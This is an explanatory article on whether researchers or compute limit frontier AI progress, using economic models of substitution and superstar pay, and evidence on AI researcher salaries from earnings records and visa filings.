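# Researcher pay and the question of whether talent or compute limits frontier AI progress

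## What it means for talent or compute to be the bottleneck

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the best current performance. Their two main inputs are the work of researchers and engineers, and compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres. Investors, researchers and forecasters disagree about which input limits the pace of progress. Pay became part of the argument in 2025, when labs competing for a few well-known researchers offered packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Some observers took the offers as proof that talented people had become the scarce input. Others, including people who have worked in the labs, describe researchers with good ideas waiting for access to chips.

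This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the word "bottleneck", which people use in two senses that can give opposite answers for the same lab.

### How a frontier lab uses people and compute

Work on a new model begins long before the training run that produces it. A researcher thinks of a change, for instance to the model's internal structure or to the mixture of text it learns from, and writes code to test it on a small model. If the small model improves, the researcher repeats the test on larger ones, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Staff also use chips to generate synthetic data (text that AI models write for other models to learn from) and to train models that the company never releases.

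The lab commits to a large training run only after this, using many chips for weeks or months to train a single model to predict text. The next stage is post-training, in which the lab trains the model on narrower material, such as legal documents or computer code, and often uses reinforcement learning, where the model learns tasks by trial and error. The finished model then needs additional chips to answer customers' requests.

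Research compute is the compute a lab uses to develop models rather than serve users. Experiment compute is the part used to test ideas before or alongside the final training run, and it is probably the larger part. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated for the research institute Epoch AI that final runs, including post-training, took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3% and 22.6% for Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. These estimates cover only three companies, have wide error bars, and measure spending rather than computation. Because chips sit idle between experiments and after failed jobs, experiments make up a smaller share of computation than of spending. Even so, labs seem to use most of their research compute to find out what works. Denain and Wu point out that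 a competitor who learned the answers could copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. The same reasoning suggests why a lab might pay a great deal for someone who already knows which experiments to skip.

Labs have to decide which ideas get chips. Google Brain, a research group that Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, used to give each researcher credits to spend on an internal market where chip prices moved with demand. Researchers pooled their credits and borrowed from teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Former employees described that system and the present one in Bloomberg's *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026), which Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished in full. Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but that compute becomes scarce when the company is training a large model. In 2024, Google paused some research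 projects for about three months because of one large training run, according to former Google researcher Andrew Dai, and some people abandoned their work. Google's search and cloud units compete for the same chips.

AI systems now do part of the research labour too. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic proposed to report regularly how much of its research AI performs. Two months later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated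 speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. AI assistance also makes talent and compute harder to separate, since AI systems run on chips and a lab with more compute can put more of them to work.

### The two positions

In *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, written for the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital in June 2025, the investor David Cahn argued that talent was the bottleneck. He recalled that a year earlier everyone had been talking about the size of chip clusters, and the cost of building models had reduced the field to five contenders. By mid-2025 compute looked more abundant. New companies such as Thinking Machines and DeepSeek presented talent, not scale, as their advantage, and Cahn thought Google and Meta had both learned that large clusters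 alone were not enough. He argued that the next advance would need a breakthrough, which talented people would have to find, and he called talent an "illiquid bottleneck". On this view, a rich company can order more chips but must compete for a limited number of exceptional people, which drives up their pay.

The abundance lasted less than a year. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in April that people at several frontier labs worried they had spent too little on compute, or had failed to secure the power, chips or data centre leases they now needed. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the company that spring as "compute constrained in the near term". The shortage makes Cahn's picture of the market look out of date, but the claim about people could hold whether or not chips are plentiful. A different weakness is that very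 high pay can arise without a general shortage of talent. Through what economists call the superstar effect, small differences in ability can produce large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market.

People who think compute is the bottleneck argue that a lab has more plausible ideas than it can test, so the supply of chips decides how many it tries and how soon. Dai's departure from Google is an example. While playing a board game in 2025, Dai photographed the board and asked Gemini, Google's main AI model, who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. Dai wanted to work on the problem, concluded that Google would not spare enough compute for it, and left to found a company, Elorian. Fortune (2026) found that chips are scarce even for researchers at Nvidia, which designs most of them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described allocating chips at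 OpenAI as "pain and suffering".

But a queue is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers inside a company do not usually pay for the chips they use, and people ask for more of anything that is free. A lab could have a long queue even if the next thousand chips would add little to its progress. Dai's difficulty also arose because Google's managers preferred to use the company's compute for Gemini and customers. Anna Goldie, another former DeepMind researcher, turned down Google's offer of more compute if she stayed. She raised $335 million for a start-up and obtained about as much compute as Google had offered.

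Comparisons between companies support the compute position more firmly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asked whether labs with a tenth of the frontier's compute could catch up through better ideas, and concluded that they probably could not. Many of the most notable innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which had the most compute. But Epoch AI adds that the labs with the most compute probably also have the best researchers, because they can pay the most and hire from everyone else. Goldie's case hints at a further link, since Google treated compute as something that might keep a researcher from leaving. If compute attracts talent and talent attracts the money for more compute, we cannot tell which input made the difference by comparing strong labs with weak ones.

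### Per percent or per dollar

Suppose a lab spends $8 billion a year on compute and $2 billion on staff. Suppose also that 1% more compute would add 0.6% to its rate of progress if staff stayed the same, and that 1% more staff would add 0.3% if compute stayed the same. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to any lab.

| | Compute | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $8 billion | $2 billion |
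| Cost of 1% more | $80 million | $20 million |
| Progress gained from 1% more | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Progress gained from an extra $10 million | 0.075% | 0.15% |

A 1% increase in compute does twice as much as a 1% increase in staff, so compute is the bottleneck per percent. But 1% more staff costs only a quarter as much as 1% more compute, so a dollar spent on staff does twice as much as a dollar spent on compute, and staff is the bottleneck per dollar. Two people could therefore agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether talent or compute is the bottleneck. Someone who wants to know how AI progress would change if the supply of chips grew by half needs the per-percent figure, while a lab's finance chief deciding where to spend the next $10 million needs the per-dollar figure.

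The finance chief in this example should move money from compute to staff. As the money moves, each new hire adds a little less than the one before, and the lab loses a little more with each chip it gives up. If the 0.6 and the 0.3 hold throughout, the best split of the $10 billion is about $6.7 billion for compute and $3.3 billion for staff. At that point, an extra $10 million spent on either one buys a gain of 0.09%. A lab that can freely buy both inputs at market prices should end up near such a split. Neither input is then a bottleneck per dollar, although a 1% increase in compute still adds twice as much as a 1% increase in staff.

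*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this reasoning to METR's finding. If AI tools made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion, so that it could test the extra ideas. After accounting for that expansion, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80%. The model assumes that 1% more labour adds about 0.55% to software progress and 1% more research compute adds about 0.45%. These weights are much closer together than those in the table.

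An input is therefore a bottleneck in the strict sense only if the lab cannot get more of it soon, whatever it pays. Chips on order are candidates, along with the power and buildings they require. Epoch AI projects that if every tenfold increase in a lab's stock of compute adds a year to the wait for large build-outs, a cluster that simple extrapolation would place around 2030 will arrive around 2035. Labs can still expand quickly in the shorter run, so a chip shortage can be severe for a year and then ease. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending roughly three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025.

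The other possible bottleneck is people with rare experience. Few companies train models at the largest scale, so few people have done it, and a newcomer needs time on such a project to learn what they know. Cahn describes employment agreements in AI as "short-term and liquid", which is consistent with the "illiquid bottleneck" if the first phrase applies to a single lab and the second to the whole industry. A single lab can hire an experienced researcher from a rival next month, but that adds nobody to the industry. Frontier labs as a group have more room to add chips than experienced researchers. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other users, and the labs could in principle outbid some of them.

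### Complements and substitutes

So far we have treated the 0.6 and the 0.3 as fixed, but whether they stay fixed depends on how well one input can substitute for the other.

In a bakery with one oven and one baker, a second baker adds little if the oven is always full, and a second oven adds little if the baker has no time to spare. Ovens and bakers are complements, meaning that more of one adds little without more of the other. Two brands of flour are substitutes, because a baker who runs out of one can use the other. Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere in between, and economists use a single number, the elasticity of substitution, to describe how easily one input can replace the other.

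Researchers and compute are complements to some degree. As Tadepalli argues, a researcher without chips cannot tell good ideas from bad, and chips are of little use until somebody thinks of an experiment to run on them. Each can also partly replace the other. A researcher with good judgement reaches a result in fewer experiments, and a lab with spare chips can try many variants without choosing carefully. Dai looks for recruits who have worked with limited resources, to get more out of Elorian's compute. Epoch AI likewise thinks that a shortage of compute pushes labs towards efficient methods, with DeepSeek the usual example, but it doubts that efficiency can close a tenfold gap in compute.

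If talent and compute are strong complements, a lab that doubles its staff without buying chips soon gains almost nothing from further hiring, and compute becomes the bottleneck in both senses. If they are close substitutes, a shortage of either does limited harm. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a middle case in which labour and experiment compute matter about equally. In that case, a lab with no extra compute for experiments would need its researchers to work about four times as fast to double the rate at which it finds better algorithms.

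Forecasters care whether talent or compute is the bottleneck because AI systems may soon add research labour much faster than anyone can build data centres. If that labour can replace most of the missing compute, AI could improve AI very quickly on existing chips, which they call a software-only intelligence explosion. If progress is instead limited by how many experiments researchers can run, it will stay tied to the supply of chips.

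## What high pay can and cannot reveal about scarcity

Economic theory partly supports inferring scarce talent from high pay, because someone who earns $100 million usually has few close substitutes, or at least the bidders think so. But the size of the offer also depends on how much compute the researcher will direct, so it is poor evidence of whether a lab is shorter of people or chips.

### Pay in a competitive market

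In the standard model of a competitive market, pay approaches the revenue from a worker's marginal product, which is the extra output an employer gains by adding that worker and changing nothing else. Suppose a researcher would add $5 million a year to the revenue of any of several labs, and one of them pays $2 million. Another lab can offer $3 million and still profit, and a third can then offer $4 million. With enough bidders, pay ends up near $5 million.

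Even where the result holds, pay measures what one more worker is worth to an employer that already has particular chips, staff and customers. In *Superstars & Mediocrities*, his lecture slides for MIT economics students, Autor (2026) notes that wages need not be proportional to skill when output depends on the capital or customers that come with the job. With the same skills, a researcher could add $1 million in value at a small lab and $50 million at a large one.

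The market for AI researchers also differs from the textbook one because few companies can make full use of someone who knows how to train the largest models. If a researcher is worth $100 million to one lab and $60 million to the only other serious bidder, the first lab needs to offer just over $60 million. An employer that can pay a worker less than their marginal product has monopsony power. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023) cites a model in which companies gain this power through acquihires, purchases of start-ups for the sake of their employees. In the model, the buyer removes the employer that would have bid hardest for those people, which lowers their wages.

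Offers are also secret. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the news outlet The Information in July 2025 that many of the figures reported about his company's hiring were inaccurate. Siegler, in *Meta's AI Relativity Theory*, thought the rest of the interview confirmed the figures' rough scale. When offers aren't public, a researcher who never seeks an outside offer can earn far less than an equally good colleague who does, and outsiders may mistake the pay gap for a difference in ability.

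Bidders also make mistakes. If five labs each guess what a researcher is worth, the lab with the highest guess tends to win, and its guess is probably too high even if the five are right on average. Employers misjudge even people with long public records. *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* (Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö, 2022) used four decades of performance data on football managers and found that more than a fifth of the experienced managers whom clubs hired had shown less ability than the average recent novice. Around 40% fell below the standard that would have maximised the workforce's average ability in the long run.

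Employers prefer people with a proven record, so capable people whom nobody has tried stay out of the market. Autor asks how much of the scarcity of talent exists because talented people haven't been discovered. This matters for AI because researchers can prove their skill at large-scale training only on large training runs, and compute limits the number of those runs. Some of the apparent shortage of talent could therefore be an indirect result of the shortage of chips.

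### How a large compute budget raises pay

Suppose a researcher makes a lab's $10 billion a year of research compute 1% more productive, perhaps by cancelling experiments that would have failed. The lab would otherwise have to buy another $100 million of compute a year to get the same benefit, so the researcher is worth $100 million a year. At a lab that spends $100 million a year on research compute, the same researcher making the same 1% difference is worth $1 million a year.

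This calculation also works when chips are scarce. If the lab cannot get more chips at the usual price, it may value an extra dollar's worth of compute at two dollars, and the researcher is then worth $200 million. Because a compute shortage can raise pay in this way, the offers of 2025 did not confirm Cahn's view that compute had become abundant.

The $100 million is a ceiling, because the lab could hire someone else nearly as good. In a simple example, three labs each have room for one lead researcher, and three candidates, A, B and C, would raise the productivity of any lab's compute by slightly different amounts. C could earn $1 million outside AI.

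| Lab's research compute | Researcher it hires | Gain in productivity | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | A | 1.0% | $7–16 million |
| $5 billion | B | 0.9% | $2–6 million |
| $1 billion | C | 0.8% | $1 million |

B's advantage of 0.1 percentage points over C is worth $1 million to the smallest lab and $5 million to the middle one. B must earn at least $1 million more than C, or the smallest lab would outbid the middle one for B. B cannot earn over $5 million more than C, or the middle lab would rather have C. By the same reasoning, A earns $5–10 million more than B. So A, who is 25% better than C, earns between 7 and 16 times as much. If all three compute budgets tripled and nobody's ability changed, A's pay would rise to between $19 million and $46 million.

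Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), worked out this logic for chief executives. They rank both companies and executives from the top, and in equilibrium the best executive runs the largest company. In its simplest form, their condition for pay w at rank n is

w′(n) = C × S(n) × T′(n)

where S is the size of the company, T is talent and C is a constant for how strongly talent affects earnings. The extra pay for moving up one rank equals the extra talent multiplied by the size of the company that will use it. When Gabaix and Landier fitted the model to American data, they found tiny differences in talent. Replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a company's value by only 0.016%, yet the best earns over 500% more. In their main version of the model, growth in the market value of large companies explains the entire sixfold rise in chief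 executives' pay between 1980 and 2003.

The link between company size and executive pay held through the financial crisis. *CEO Pay and Firm Size* (Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat) reports that average firm value fell by 17% from 2007 to 2009 while pay fell by 28%, and that both then rose by about a fifth by 2011. *Studies of talent markets* (Terviö, 2003) attributes this link mainly to differences between companies, not between managers. Other economists argue that executives are paid too much because weak boards allow it. This objection applies less easily to AI researchers, who do not control the boards of the companies that hire them.

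If researcher pay works the same way, it should follow compute budgets. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $650 billion in 2026. If research compute grew at the same rate, top pay should have risen by around 70%. This prediction is rough because much of the money goes on chips that serve customers rather than research.

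Andrew Ng, who has led AI research at several companies, made a simpler version of the argument in a letter to readers, *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M* (2025). A typical software start-up spends 70–80% of its money on salaries, while a company that trains large models spends mostly on hardware. Meta planned capital spending of $66–72 billion that year, so Ng thought it was "not irrational" to spend a few billion more on salaries to make sure the hardware was used well. He compared Netflix, which spends $18 billion a year on content and can pay its 14,000 employees above the market rate, with Foxconn, a manufacturer that has over a million workers and must control wages tightly. Zuckerberg told The Information much the same about Meta and said it needed 50 or 70 top researchers. Paying 70 people $25 million a year each would cost $1.75 billion, or about 2.5% of the planned capital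 spending.

A small share of the budget explains why Meta can afford such salaries, but not why it would choose to pay them. The explanation also needs the step in the $10 billion example, that a researcher changes how much the hardware produces. Ng had included that step when running an AI team a decade earlier, using spreadsheets to model how much different combinations of employees and chips would produce and choosing the mix that produced most for the budget. Ng wrote that the best mix has since shifted strongly towards chips. Pay per researcher and the share of money going to compute can therefore rise together.

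Labs also offer researchers more than cash. Zuckerberg said recruits now ask for the most chips and the fewest people reporting to them, and he called compute per researcher an underreported reason for joining Meta. If researchers accept less money where they get more chips, a very high salary may partly make up for something else a lab lacks.

### The superstar effect

In the superstar effect, which the economist Sherwin Rosen described in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay. This happens when one person's work can reach a large market and quantity is a poor replacement for quality. For example, any number of people can watch the same film, and hearing a lesser singer twice is a poor replacement for hearing a better one once.

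Anson Ho applied these conditions to AI in Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026). Pay data for other jobs fit the first condition. An American actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers. AI researchers have unusual reach because a handful of models serve ChatGPT's nearly one billion users, so one improvement can benefit all of them at once.

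For the second condition, Ho imagines a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher gets insights from three of the ten, and a "merely very good" researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers does not help much, because the lab has no spare experiments to give them and they get the same two insights. The star's advantage is knowing which ten experiments to run, a skill often called research taste.

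The illustration depends on the limit of ten experiments. If the lab could run fifteen, and the very good researchers still learned something from a fifth of them, they would reach three insights without the star. So the star is worth as much as five more large experiments, or $100 million if each costs $20 million. If chips became much cheaper, the star's value would fall too. In Ho's account, star pay is high partly because compute is scarce.

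Ho also assumes that the very good researchers all think alike. If two of them drew different lessons from the same ten experiments, they could have up to four insights between them, more than the star's three. The star's edge is also not tiny, since three insights is 50% more than the two that others get. Even so, the example shows how a modest advantage can justify a large premium when a lab cannot get that advantage by hiring more people.

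A hundredfold gap in pay need not mean a hundredfold gap in ability. Ho estimates that star researchers earn over a hundred times as much as an average postdoctoral researcher in AI, but thinks the gap in quality could be much smaller. A smaller gap would matter for forecasts in which AI systems imitate the best researchers.

*Stardom and Talent* (Adler 2005) argues, against Rosen, that stars in the arts are often no more talented than far less successful rivals. Audiences may prefer a famous artist simply because other people know the work too. Labs have better ways of judging a researcher than record buyers have of judging a singer, and more to lose from a bad choice. But a well-known researcher can still attract investors and other recruits, so a lab might reasonably pay extra for fame.

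### How large the differences in ability could be

The superstar effect can explain the pay without large differences in ability, but such differences may still exist, and an older argument suggests that they do.

The physicist William Shockley counted the publications of researchers in several laboratories and found that some produced at least fifty times as much as others (*On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, 1957). One of his explanations was that publishing a paper takes a series of separate skills, and a weakness in any of them can make the project fail. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers* describes the eight he listed, which range from thinking of a good problem and recognising a worthwhile result to persisting after a journal asks for changes. If output is proportional to the product of the eight,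 someone who is 50% better than average at each will produce about 26 times as much (1.5⁸) as someone who is average at each.

Multiplication also explains the shape of the distribution of output. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its parts, and a sum of many independent parts tends towards a normal distribution, or bell curve. Output is then lognormal, with most people near the bottom and a few far above them. Ho notes that AI research may combine skills in the same way, since some people are good at coordinating chips, others at engineering and others at inventing algorithms. With only those three skills, someone 50% better than average at each would be 3.4 times as productive as the average.

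In the laboratories Shockley studied, the best researcher might produce ten times as much as the average one but earn only 50–100% more. Shockley concluded that managers should hire the most productive people even at much higher salaries. On this view, AI labs have merely abandoned pay scales that hid real differences in productivity, and pay may still understate those differences.

But a count of publications is a weak measure of ability. Readers of the essay on Shockley pointed out that early recognition also brings money and collaborators, which make the next success easier. Inside a lab, a researcher whose first idea works gets more compute, runs more experiments and builds a better record than an equally able colleague whose first idea failed. Teams also weaken the multiplication of skills, because a colleague can supply the skill that one person lacks. The distribution of pay cannot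 show whether skills multiply, because multiplied skills and the superstar effect both produce a few very high earners.

Star pay also requires stars to be few. If a lab already employs many researchers of the same quality, one more may add little. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, provide a way to see how quickly the value could fall. They compare research to picking apples from a tree, where each apple is an improvement that somebody could find. After an amount of effort x, the share of apples still on the tree is

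apples remaining = e^(−rx)

where r is the rate at which researchers find them. If each researcher finds a tenth of what remains on a tree of 100 apples, the first picks 10, the second 9 and the tenth about 4. The twentieth picks fewer than 1.5, despite being just as good as the first.

This result assumes that researchers search independently, without dividing up the tree or seeking out places that others have neglected, and that each unit of effort finds apples at a rate proportional to the number left. Ho calls both assumptions debatable, because researchers can coordinate and differ in what they notice. Either would make an additional researcher more valuable than the formula implies. Cunningham and Shetty also assume that progress depends only on thinking, not on compute, so we cannot use their model to decide whether a lab should hire people or buy chips.

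How far the value of each new researcher falls also depends on how one measures progress. In the example, each researcher adds less than the one before in absolute terms but still removes 10% of what is left. If the apples left on the tree represent the cost of training a model to a given standard, the twentieth researcher cuts that cost by 10%, just as the first did. For a lab that spends a fixed $10 billion a year on compute, the twentieth cut may be worth about as much as the first. The example therefore weakens the case for high pay for the twentieth researcher only if the lab's revenue depends on the absolute number of improvements.

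Cunningham and Shetty built the model mainly to compare humans with AI agents, which they assume can reach only the lower branches. If λ is the share of apples within an agent's reach, then

apples remaining = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

where H stands for humans and A for agents. When λ is 0.8, no number of agents can pick the last fifth of the apples. As an illustration they describe a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. A new training method called Muon, which people invented, cut the time by 21%, while two changes that AI systems had contributed by early 2026 saved about 1% each.

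The same formula could describe two groups of researchers. If only a few people can find the deepest ideas, a lab with hundreds of good researchers would still pay a great deal for one of those few, because the others would not have found those ideas. Among equally able researchers, however, the value of adding one more would still fall as their number grew. Very high pay would then be evidence that a particular kind of researcher is rare, even if researchers in general are not.

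### Rival explanations and what each predicts

Rare ability and the superstar effect both concern how well someone does research. A lab may also pay for what a researcher knows, for a team they can lead, or to keep them away from a competitor.

A researcher who leaves a frontier lab remembers the results of its expensive experiments, and Ng mentions insight into a competitor's technology as a reason for Meta's offers. Such knowledge should affect pay differently from ability, because it goes out of date and a lab needs to learn it only once. A second hire from the same team should therefore bring less new knowledge.

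Many stars also manage other researchers. Noam Brown, whom Ho uses as an example of a star, recently described himself as a manager at OpenAI. Someone who makes fifty colleagues 10% more productive adds as much as five more colleagues would, without being a better researcher than any of them. Zuckerberg has described recruits who want few people reporting to them, which suggests that this effect matters less at Meta. Meta also wanted a small group whose members could each understand the whole project.

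Labs in a race have a further motive. If a lab believes that it is competing for a prize worth $1 trillion, raising its chance of winning by one percentage point is worth $10 billion. Hiring a researcher from a competitor can raise that chance even if the researcher then contributes nothing. Benkert and colleagues analyse a related case, in which two competing companies can each buy a start-up from an unrelated market for its staff. Suppose the team is worth $100 million where it is and only $80 million to the first company. Buying it for $100 million would lose $20 million. But suppose there is also a 60% chance that the competitor would otherwise buy the team, put it to better use and cost the first company $50 million in profits. By acting first, the company avoids an expected loss of $30 million, so it comes out $10 million ahead. (The figures are invented, but they follow the structure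 of the model.)

Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding. It is worse than hoarding patents, because a company can license out a patent it cannot use well, but it does not own its employees and cannot license them. They find hoarding most likely when there are few competitors, particularly when a dominant company faces a challenger, and less likely when the companies bid at the same time or the start-up can bargain hard. There are few frontier labs, but a famous researcher usually has several offers at once, which makes hoarding less likely than it would otherwise be with so few labs. When a lab does hoard talent, it pays a researcher more than their contribution to AI progress as a whole is worth, because it is also paying to keep them from a competitor.

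Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Pay | Tenure and job moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rare ability | High even at labs with modest compute | Strong results continue across several employers |
| Superstar effect | Rises and falls with compute budgets | The best researchers gather at the labs with the most compute |
| Trade secrets | Highest just after leaving a leading lab, even for junior staff | People move from leading labs to those behind; later hires from the same team earn less |
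| Management of teams | Rises with the size and record of the team | Colleagues move together; results suffer when a manager moves alone |
| Denying a rival | Jumps when a competitor makes an offer | Some hires get little important work, and many leave or lose their jobs early |

More than one explanation for high pay can apply to the same person, and some of them fit the same evidence. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* (2026), a study of 42,000 AI researchers, found that as pay premiums in industry rose, researchers became more concentrated in large, established companies. Both the superstar effect and hoarding by large companies would produce this pattern. Benkert and colleagues cite evidence that people who join through an acquihire leave sooner than ordinary recruits, which fits hoarding, but they add that these people may simply prefer working at start-ups.

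Performance after a move is more informative than the offer, because all five explanations predict a high offer. *Are superstars as good when they move jobs?* (The Economist, 2025) cites research on other industries suggesting that stars do best when they move to a higher-performing company. They lose relationships and knowledge of how their old company worked, but their new surroundings make better use of their talent. Stars hired by a lab that is trying to catch up may therefore do less well, although The Economist thinks such hiring may make more sense in AI, where the latest knowledge is so valuable.

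Rare ability and the superstar effect are the hardest pair to separate. Separating them would require giving different researchers the same compute and comparing what they achieve. METR's RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that human experts have also attempted, comes closest to this comparison. But Ho points out that its tasks are small and self-contained, whereas researchers at frontier labs work with many colleagues on projects that have millions of lines of code and no clear measure of success.

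## What top AI researchers are paid

Public evidence on researchers' pay becomes less reliable as the sums get larger. Government earnings records cover tens of thousands of people, but they stop in 2021 and obscure the highest earnings. Visa filings give exact salaries at frontier labs but leave out stock, which can be worth more than the salary. The only evidence for offers of $100 million or more comes from press reports, and many of their sources had a reason to overstate or understate the figures.

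### Earnings records up to 2021

The most systematic source is *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a working paper by the economist Ufuk Akcigit and three colleagues. They linked authors in Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of publications, to the quarterly earnings records that American states collect for unemployment insurance, which cover over 95% of private-sector jobs. Because many people share a name, they required both a matching name and a job at the institution named on the paper within two years of its publication. They matched 63% of author-paper pairs. They counted people as AI researchers if their main field of publication was one of seven, including machine learning, computer vision and data science, which gave them 42,000 researchers between 2001 and 2021.

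In industry, the earnings needed to be in the top 1% of AI researchers rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. In universities, they rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. For industry scientists in all fields, the threshold rose from about $835,000 to $1.25 million, so the best-paid AI researchers in industry went from earning much less than other top scientists to earning much more.

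Most of the increase came after 2010. Akcigit and colleagues link it to the arrival of large collections of labelled images, faster chips and neural networks that could use both. The timing fits the argument that pay follows compute, but so much changed in those years that timing alone cannot separate the effect of compute on pay from the effect of the researchers' own discoveries.

The $1.94 million is the threshold for the top 1%, not their average pay. To protect privacy, the economists had to report the mean of eleven people around the 99th percentile, so a single package of $50 million would leave the figure unchanged. The threshold for the top 10% was $517,300 in 2021, so the top 1% threshold was 3.75 times as high, up from 2.5 times in 2001. If the threshold for the top 0.1% was 3.75 times as high again in 2021, the best-paid thousandth of industry researchers, or roughly 20 people,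 earned more than $7 million each. That is an extrapolation, but it suggests that pay had become very unequal before the bidding of 2025.

In the same records, the number of AI researchers in industry grew from about 3,500 around 2000 to 22,500 around 2020. Such an increase in supply would normally push pay down, so demand must have grown even faster. Most of the benefit went to the highest earners. Average earnings for men in industry rose by about a third between 2001–2010 and 2011–2021, while the threshold for the top 1% more than tripled over the whole period.

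Akcigit and colleagues estimated what researchers gain by leaving academia. They compared people who moved from a university to a company with people of the same age and field who moved between university jobs. Both groups had chosen to change jobs, which removes some of the differences between people who move and people who stay. Three years after the move, those who had left academia earned 63% more relative to the comparison group. For scientists in all fields, the figure was 23%.

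Part of the 63% may reflect a low starting point. Two years before moving, AI researchers who left academia earned on average about 37% less than those who changed universities, perhaps because more of them were doctoral students or postdocs. Among all scientists, the gap was about 20%. Almost any permanent job is a large percentage raise for someone on a student's income, so the premium for an established professor could be smaller.

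Researchers who left also published about 64% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents. The percentage rise in patents is large because patents were rare. Before leaving, these researchers averaged about two papers and 0.06 patents a year, so the change amounts to roughly 1.3 fewer papers and 0.3 more patents. The patent estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about twice the earlier rate to 18 times. Companies have patent lawyers and an incentive to patent, so the rise does not show that the researchers had more ideas. Outsiders compare researchers mainly by their publications, so the fall in papers makes pay harder to interpret.

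The study has three gaps as a guide to pay at frontier labs. Its "industry" category includes every employer except universities and similar institutions, so a hospital statistician who publishes on machine learning counts alongside a researcher at OpenAI. It excludes engineers who have never published. Its earnings data include stock only when it vests or when an employee exercises an option (the right to buy shares at a fixed price). If an employee receives shares worth $1 million that later rise to $10 million, the data include only the $1 million. Such gains could make up most of a researcher's wealth at a fast-growing start-up.

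The data also end in 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. The study is strong evidence that the gap between top and ordinary pay had widened by then, but its figures are very conservative estimates of what the best researchers earn now.

### Pay at frontier labs

An American company that hires a skilled foreign worker on an H-1B visa has to declare the salary to the Department of Labor. These filings are the best evidence of base pay at particular labs. PYMNTS's *AI Startups* summarises filings that Business Insider collected, made before Meta's hiring drive in mid-2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* gives later figures for OpenAI, and OpenAI's own advertisement for a research scientist includes a pay range.

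| Employer and staff | Yearly base pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 29 technical staff | $200,000–530,000 | PYMNTS |
| Anthropic, 14 technical staff | $300,000–690,000 | PYMNTS |
| Thinking Machines, 4 technical staff | $450,000–500,000 | PYMNTS |
| OpenAI, research scientists, later filings | $245,000–685,000 | Entrepreneur |
| OpenAI, research scientist, advertised | $250,000–445,000 | OpenAI |

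OpenAI's highest salary is $155,000 higher in the later filings. Competition from Meta may explain this, since OpenAI said in 2025 that it was "recalibrating" pay in response. But the two sets of filings cover different people, and a single senior recruit could raise the maximum.

Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC — H-1B Sponsored Salaries* covers a larger set of Anthropic filings. It gives a median of $315,000 for 223 "members of technical staff" in 2025 and a maximum of $690,000 for research engineers, which matches the PYMNTS maximum. However, the site lists exactly 62 posts in each of finance, recruiting and data science, which looks like a mistake in how it grouped the filings, so its maximum deserves more trust than its medians.

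Base salaries within a lab are fairly close together. In visa filings, OpenAI's best-paid research scientist earns less than three times the base salary of the worst-paid. The very large differences in researchers' pay must therefore come mainly from stock and bonuses, which the filings omit. Fortune (2026) puts stock grants for research scientists at a start-up in its fourth main round of funding at $2–4 million. If such a grant vests over four years, as is common, it adds $0.5–1 million a year. OpenAI's average stock compensation across all employees is higher, at about $1.5 million a year.

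Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own salary, stock and bonus, partly fills this gap. Its figures are less reliable than those in the filings because people choose whether to take part. Staff at private companies also have to estimate the value of shares they may not be able to sell for years. Very senior researchers are few and easy to identify, so they have good reason not to report.

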